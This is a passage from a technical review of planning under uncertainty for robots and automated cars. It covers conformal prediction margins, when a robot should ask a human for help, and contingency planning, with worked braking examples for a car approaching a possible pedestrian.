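where κ limits how strongly a change in the margin can affect people's motion through the robot's plan. In a simulation with six drones, the margin started at 8 metres, the recordings called for 1.31 and κ was 0.6. The next margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 ≈ 3.8 metres. It settled at about 1 metre after several rounds, with coverage above the 90% target throughout.

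They also simulated a car and a pedestrian who moved away from it, and predicted the pedestrian's path with a model that ignored this reaction. With margins calibrated only once, the share of pedestrian paths that stayed within the predicted region fell to almost zero. The new method kept that share at the 90% target with a margin of about 0.78 metres, compared with 0.54 metres for the one-time margins. In the drone simulation, all the methods avoided collisions, probably because the other drones had also learned to avoid collisions.

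The method needs a starting margin that is known to be safe and a value of κ that is high enough. In a simulation, researchers can work both out from the equations of motion, but for real pedestrians they would have to estimate them. The proof that the margin settles also requires κ to be below one third, though the margin settled for the drones even with κ at 0.6.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) avoids collecting new recordings in each round by simulating how people would respond to the robot's latest plan, so the reliability of its margins depends on how closely the simulated people match real ones. Lindemann and colleagues suggest a more general remedy of widening the margins until they hold for every distribution close enough to the recorded one. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, also use robust conformal prediction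 for planning in changed environments. This approach requires deciding in advance how large a change to allow for.

### What asking requires of the helper

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that a person is available and always answers correctly. In the kitchen, the robot asked for help in 67% of tasks and chose the right plan in 87%, so it did both in between 54% and 67% of tasks. If the helper were right only 80% of the time, a fifth of those plans would be wrong, and the overall share of right plans would fall to between 74% and 76%, below the 85% target.

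A robot should also ask less often when its helper is less reliable. Suppose a wrong action has a loss of 100 and a question has a loss of 5. With a perfect helper, the robot should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 95%. If the helper is wrong 20% of the time, asking has an expected loss of 5 + 20 = 25, so the robot should ask only when its own chance is below 75%. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) uses this kind of comparison in tests where a scripted helper is deliberately wrong 20% of the time. The robot has to find the cause of a failure, and in one version it can check its own sensor records instead of asking. Unlike KnowNo's rule, this comparison takes the loss from a mistake into account, but it needs a good estimate of the robot's chance of being right.

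Frequent questions could also make the helper less attentive, as long periods of uneventful driving did in Uber's test cars. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces the number of requests by retraining the language model to produce smaller sets of options, then calibrating as usual. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into formal logic, first gets a second set of options from another language model, keeps only the options in both sets, and asks a person only if more than one remains. The overlap is more likely to miss the right option than either set alone. If each set contains the right option 95% of the time, the overlap is guaranteed to contain it only 90% of the time.

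A set with two options also doesn't show why the robot is unsure. The instruction may be ambiguous, in which case only the person knows the answer, or it may be clear but hard for the model. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes later work that separates these causes. This could reduce the number of questions the helper has to answer, because a better model or another look at the scene might resolve uncertainty of the second kind.

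Asking also takes time. A robot arm can usually stand still until someone answers, but a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres in the five seconds a helper might need to read the question and reply.

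## Plans that keep several futures open until the uncertainty resolves

A moving car can often delay a decision, even though it can't wait for a person to answer a question. In contingency planning, the planner plans one initial stretch of motion that suits every predicted future, followed by a separate branch for each. The car follows the shared stretch until it can tell which future is happening, then takes the matching branch. The planner accepts a shared stretch only if the car could safely follow each branch from the end of that stretch.

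### A pedestrian 30 metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 30 metres from a point where a pedestrian may step into the road. In one second, the pedestrian will either have stepped out or clearly have stayed on the kerb. The car can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared, and we assume for simplicity that its brakes act instantly.

| Planner | Braking in the first second | Speed after 1 s | Distance left | Distance needed to stop |
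|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts "will not cross" | None | 15 m/s | 15 m | 18.8 m |
| Assumes the worst | 3.75 m/s² | 11.3 m/s | 16.9 m | 10.5 m |
| Keeps both futures open | 1.3 m/s² | 13.7 m/s | 15.6 m | 15.6 m |

If the pedestrian steps out, a car whose planner relied on the prediction hits them at about 6.7 metres per second despite full braking. The planner that assumes the pedestrian will step out can stop the car easily, but it slows a lot for someone who may never cross. The contingency plan brakes just enough to keep a stop possible. After braking at *a* metres per second squared for one second, the car is moving at 15 − *a* metres per second and has 15 + *a*/2 metres left. It can still stop in time if its stopping distance, (15 − *a*)²/12 metres, is no more than that. The smallest such *a* is about 1.3.

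From 40 metres away, the car would still have 25 metres left after a second at full speed, so it does not need to brake yet. It can wait that second at any distance above 33.75 metres.

The plan has no slack for other errors. On a wet road that limits braking to 5 metres per second squared, the car that braked at 1.3 would hit the pedestrian at about 5.6 metres per second. To stop in time on that road, it would have to brake at about 2.3 in the first second.

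### What the probabilities do, and what they don't

A review of the method, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, gives a general form of the problem. In simpler notation, the planner minimises

Σ w_b · J_b

where the sum runs over the branches, J_b is the cost of branch *b*, such as delay and discomfort, and w_b is its weight, usually its probability. The solution must meet two conditions:

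- Every branch is safe at every step.
- Any two branches give the same commands until the car can tell them apart.

The second condition creates the shared stretch. Without it, the planner could make the car brake early only in the branch where the pedestrian steps out, even though the car can't yet tell which branch will occur. As in other model predictive control, the car replans at every step.

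The probabilities affect the cost but not the safety condition. Suppose the cost is the square of the braking, summed over time, and regaining speed adds nothing to it. The table shows the best braking for the first second, starting from 30 metres away.

| Chance that the pedestrian steps out | Using the cost alone | When a stop must remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² |
| 10% | 1.1 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² |
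| 50% | 3.4 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² |

When the chance of having to stop is 1%, a plan made without the safety condition relies on braking later at 7.3 metres per second squared, which the car can't do. The safety condition raises the early braking to 1.3 metres per second squared, and would do so even if the chance were one in a million. At 50%, the car brakes harder early on than safety requires, because braking early makes a likely stop gentler.

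A plan that covers only a few seconds can also end in a state from which a crash is unavoidable. Schwarting and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their shared controller. To avoid it, Zheng and colleagues recommend that every branch end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely. In the pedestrian example, the branch in which the pedestrian steps out ends with the car stopped.

### From a few paths to a tree

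*Contingency Planning Over Probabilistic Obstacle Predictions for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Hardy and Campbell, 2013) presents a planner that optimises several contingency paths together, while limiting the probability of a collision, for a car driving close to vehicles whose intentions it does not know. In simulation, the car could drive more aggressively than with a single path, without becoming less safe overall.

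The uncertainty can also be about the car itself, as in the wet-road example. The Stanford dissertation *Contingency model predictive control for automated vehicles* describes a controller that pursues its normal goal while always keeping a second trajectory available to avoid one identified hazard. The dissertation calls this approach "selectively robust" because it prepares the car only for that hazard.

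A driver may change course more than once, so a plan that branches only once may not be enough. In *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control*, Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2021) let the plan branch repeatedly. In their overtaking test, the other car could keep its speed, slow down or change lanes, and could choose again later, which gave nine possible sequences. The planner solved the whole tree in under 100 milliseconds. It overtook the other car, while a planner that had to avoid all of that car's possible paths with a single trajectory stayed behind it.

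Their branch probabilities also depend on what the automated car does. Before overtaking, it moved forward slightly, which according to the model made a lane change by the other car less likely. The model assumes that drivers tend to avoid dangerous manoeuvres, but if the other driver hasn't seen the automated car, moving forward doesn't make a lane change less likely and may put the automated car in the driver's blind spot. The simulation could not reveal this problem because the other car chose its actions using the planner's own model.

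Chen and colleagues also tested the method on a four-legged robot that had to reach waypoints while a person steered a second robot across its path. The first robot planned one route in case the second kept walking and another in case it stopped. The paper gives examples without a success rate, so the test shows that the method can run on a real robot but not how reliable it is.

### Contingency games

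A car's best path depends on what a pedestrian does, which may in turn depend on the car. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023) treat this interaction as a game in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*. For each intention the pedestrian might have, the planner looks for paths that neither the car nor the pedestrian could improve on by changing only their own. The car's commands must be the same for every intention until a branching time, when the planner expects to know the pedestrian's true intention.

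Two familiar planners are extreme cases of this design. If the branching time is now, the car has to plan for the most likely intention. If it is at the end of the plan, the car needs one path that suits every intention, because the uncertainty is assumed never to resolve.

Peters and colleagues simulated a pedestrian crossing the road and a car overtaking on a highway, with 70 starting positions for each. The planner that considered only the most likely intention failed significantly more often than those that considered several, all of which failed in less than 1% of runs. The contingency planner delayed commitment until the intention was expected to become clear. It was about as safe as a planner built on the assumption that the intention would never become clear, but it braked less and scored better on the planning objective.

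### When the car will know

In the contingency plan for the pedestrian, the car brakes at 1.3 metres per second squared because the uncertainty about the pedestrian is expected to resolve in one second. The table shows the minimum braking that would still allow the car to stop if the uncertainty resolves earlier or later.

| Answer arrives after | Braking until then |
|---|---|
| 0.75 s or less | None |
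| 1 s | 1.3 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 2.6 m/s² |
| 2 s | 3.2 m/s² |
| 3 s | 3.6 m/s² |
| Never | 3.75 m/s² |

If the plan assumes the uncertainty will resolve after one second but the pedestrian is still hesitating then, only full braking can keep a stop possible. A planner that always assumes the uncertainty will resolve at the next moment would drive on for 0.75 seconds and then brake as hard as it could. In both cases the car stays safe as long as the planner is required to keep a stop possible, but it may brake violently and unnecessarily.

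Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, show this difference in a simulation of a car approaching the crest of a hill at about 15 metres per second. Near the top, the car can see only 15 metres ahead, and a stationary vehicle may be hidden just beyond that. They compared three versions of one planner:

- A version that considered only visible vehicles kept its speed and could not stop in time.
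- A version with a safety filter, which takes over when a plan becomes unsafe, drove normally for two seconds and then braked hard whether or not a vehicle was there. If the road was clear, it accelerated quickly until the filter stopped it again.
- The contingency planner slowed early, so the filter never had to intervene, and it could still stop for a hidden vehicle.

The simulated car can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so with 15 metres of visibility it can travel at up to about 11 metres per second. Both the filter and the contingency planner keep the car within that speed, but only the contingency planner accounts for the lost visibility in advance.

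It is harder to predict when uncertainty will resolve for other people's intentions than for a hill. For each possible intention, Peters and colleagues' planner calculates how soon the person's predicted movements would raise its certainty to a threshold, which is about 96% when there are two intentions. It uses the latest of these times as the branching time. This estimate assumes that the person acts exactly as predicted and doesn't change their mind, so a hesitant pedestrian's intention will often take longer to identify. Even so, the estimate worked better than always expecting certainty at the next step, as Javdani and colleagues' robot arm does. A version with the true branching time, known only in hindsight, did better still.

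When a robot plans around several people, uncertainty about each person may resolve at a different time. In *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that had to pass two people, the second of whom started moving 1.2 to 2 seconds late. A planner with one branching time must either branch before it is clear what the second person will do or wait too long to use information about the first. Using separate branching times raised the number of successful runs from 66 to 94 out of 100. A run succeeded only if the robot passed both people within the time limit and kept a safe distance, so the failures include runs in which the robot got stuck.

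The new planner wasn't better in every case. Both planners succeeded in 62 runs, so the planner with a single branching time must have succeeded in four of the six runs where the new one failed. This contradicts Lechardoy and colleagues' statement that the single-branching-time planner also failed in most of the difficult cases. Some of the new planner's safety violations occurred because its solver had not finished reconciling the branches, so the part of the plan they were meant to share did not yet suit all of them.

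### Trees that grow too fast

Chen and colleagues' tree had nine endings because one car could choose among three actions twice. A second car with the same choices would raise the number to 81, and a third to 729. In Peters and colleagues' method, computation time grows roughly with the cube of the problem's size, so doubling the number of intentions can make the computation take about eight times as long.

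Solving the branches in parallel helps, but Lechardoy and colleagues' planner was still too slow for real use. It averaged 0.46 seconds per step, down from 1.72 for the version with one branching time, but each simulated step lasted only 0.2 seconds. In one highway test with four other vehicles, each with two possible intentions, it had to consider 16 combinations and typically took 2.14 seconds per step.

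Planners can also merge or discard branches. Hardy and Campbell (2011), in *Clustering obstacle predictions to improve contingency planning for autonomous road vehicles*, grouped similar predictions so that one path could serve each group. This works if the car should respond the same way to every prediction in a group. Similar predictions can require different responses, for example when two predicted paths differ by a metre but only one enters the car's lane. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) instead uses the positions that vehicles could reach to choose which predictions get a branch, and adjusts the branching time while the car is driving.

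#### Planners built on learned models

In most recent designs, a neural network predicts the possible futures. *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024) gives each selected prediction from a learned predictor its own branch. *CogDrive* (2025) combines learned predictions with a first stretch that must be safe under all of them. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate the movements of all the vehicles together. It generates several first stretches, adds several continuations to each, and looks for a plan that works across them. Zheng and colleagues point out that CoPlanner uses a fixed branching time, weights all the futures equally and can't guarantee that a safe plan will exist at the next step.

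The stretch that several plans share can also give a slow model time to finish. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2024 system in which a fast check flags an unusual scene and a large language model then chooses a response. While the language model runs, a branching planner keeps the possible fallback manoeuvres available. Its developers tested the system in a driving simulator and on quadcopter landings.

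The tests described here took place in simulation, except those with the four-legged robots and the quadcopter landings. In the studies by Chen, Peters and Lechardoy and their colleagues, the simulated road users behaved according to the planners' own models. The success rates in these studies therefore measure how well the planners handle uncertainty about which of the listed futures will happen, but not how well they cope when a road user does something that isn't on the list.

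### Futures without a branch

A contingency plan protects only against the futures it includes. Suppose the pedestrian in the first example steps out 20 metres from the car's starting position instead of 30, and the planner has no branch for this. After one second of braking at 1.3 metres per second squared, the car has less than 6 metres left and hits the pedestrian at about 11 metres per second. The planner that assumed the worst about the 30-metre point had no plan for this either, but its harder braking in the first second would have cut the impact speed to between 6 and 7 metres per second. A plan that is only as cautious as its listed futures require gives less protection against the others.

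In Tempe, a branching planner would probably have driven on too, because none of the predicted paths put Herzberg in front of the car until the last 1.5 seconds before impact. A robot arm has the same problem when the user's goal is missing from its list of possible goals.

Learned predictors can leave out unlikely futures because they generate only a few futures at a time. If a model generates ten independent futures, and each has a correctly estimated 1% chance of showing a pedestrian stepping out, then about 90% of the time none of the ten will show it, and the planner will have no branch for an event that the model can predict.

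The planner by Nyberg and colleagues does not depend on such a list. It minimises the cost of only one future, in which visible vehicles move as predicted and nothing emerges from hidden areas. But it accepts a plan only if the car has a safe fallback for everything that other road users could do within the traffic rules. This requirement covers far more possibilities than a handful of branches would, but it does not cover a hidden driver who breaks those rules. The method also relies on the car correctly detecting everything in view.

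### Should a very unlikely future still slow the car?

With strict safety conditions, a future with a probability of one in a million constrains the shared stretch as much as one with a probability of 50%. Chen and colleagues' planner can violate a safety condition at a penalty, which it multiplies by the branch's probability, so an unlikely collision has less influence. They can raise that influence with conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes. If the planner considers the worst 90% of outcomes, a 1% branch counts as at most 1.1%. If it considers only the worst 10%, the same branch can count as 10%, and any branch with a probability of at least 10% can count as certain. With the 10% setting, their car no longer overtook. *RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) also uses a measure of risk, which according to Zheng and colleagues multiplies the probability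 of a collision by its severity.

In the cyclist example, a collision is a loss of 1,000 and braking a loss of 5. Suppose that slowing gently for one second is a loss of 0.5 on the same scale. Slowing is then worthwhile if the chance that it prevents a collision is above 0.05%. If a pedestrian has a one in 10,000 chance of stepping out, driving on has an expected loss of only 0.1, so the planner should ignore the branch in which the pedestrian steps out. Otherwise, a street full of parked cars, each of which might hide someone, could keep the car at a crawl.

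However, the planner shouldn't apply this threshold to each branch separately, because it could discard unlikely branches that together justify acting. Suppose 20 different people might step out, each with a probability of 0.04%, and the same gentle slowing would protect all of them. Each branch is below the threshold, but the probability that at least one person steps out is about 0.8%, and the combined expected loss is 8, so slowing is worthwhile.

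The planner also needs to be careful about discarding a branch once another driver's intention seems clear. Zheng and colleagues give 95% as an illustrative level at which a planner might treat that intention as settled. If the remaining 5% would lead to a collision with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from that branch is 50, ten times the loss from braking. Very small probabilities are also hard to verify by testing.

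If a future is too unlikely to justify full protection, the planner could limit the severity of a collision instead of ruling it out. In the pedestrian example, braking at 0.65 metres per second squared in the first second, half of what a full stop requires, would reduce the impact speed from 6.7 to 4.7 metres per second.
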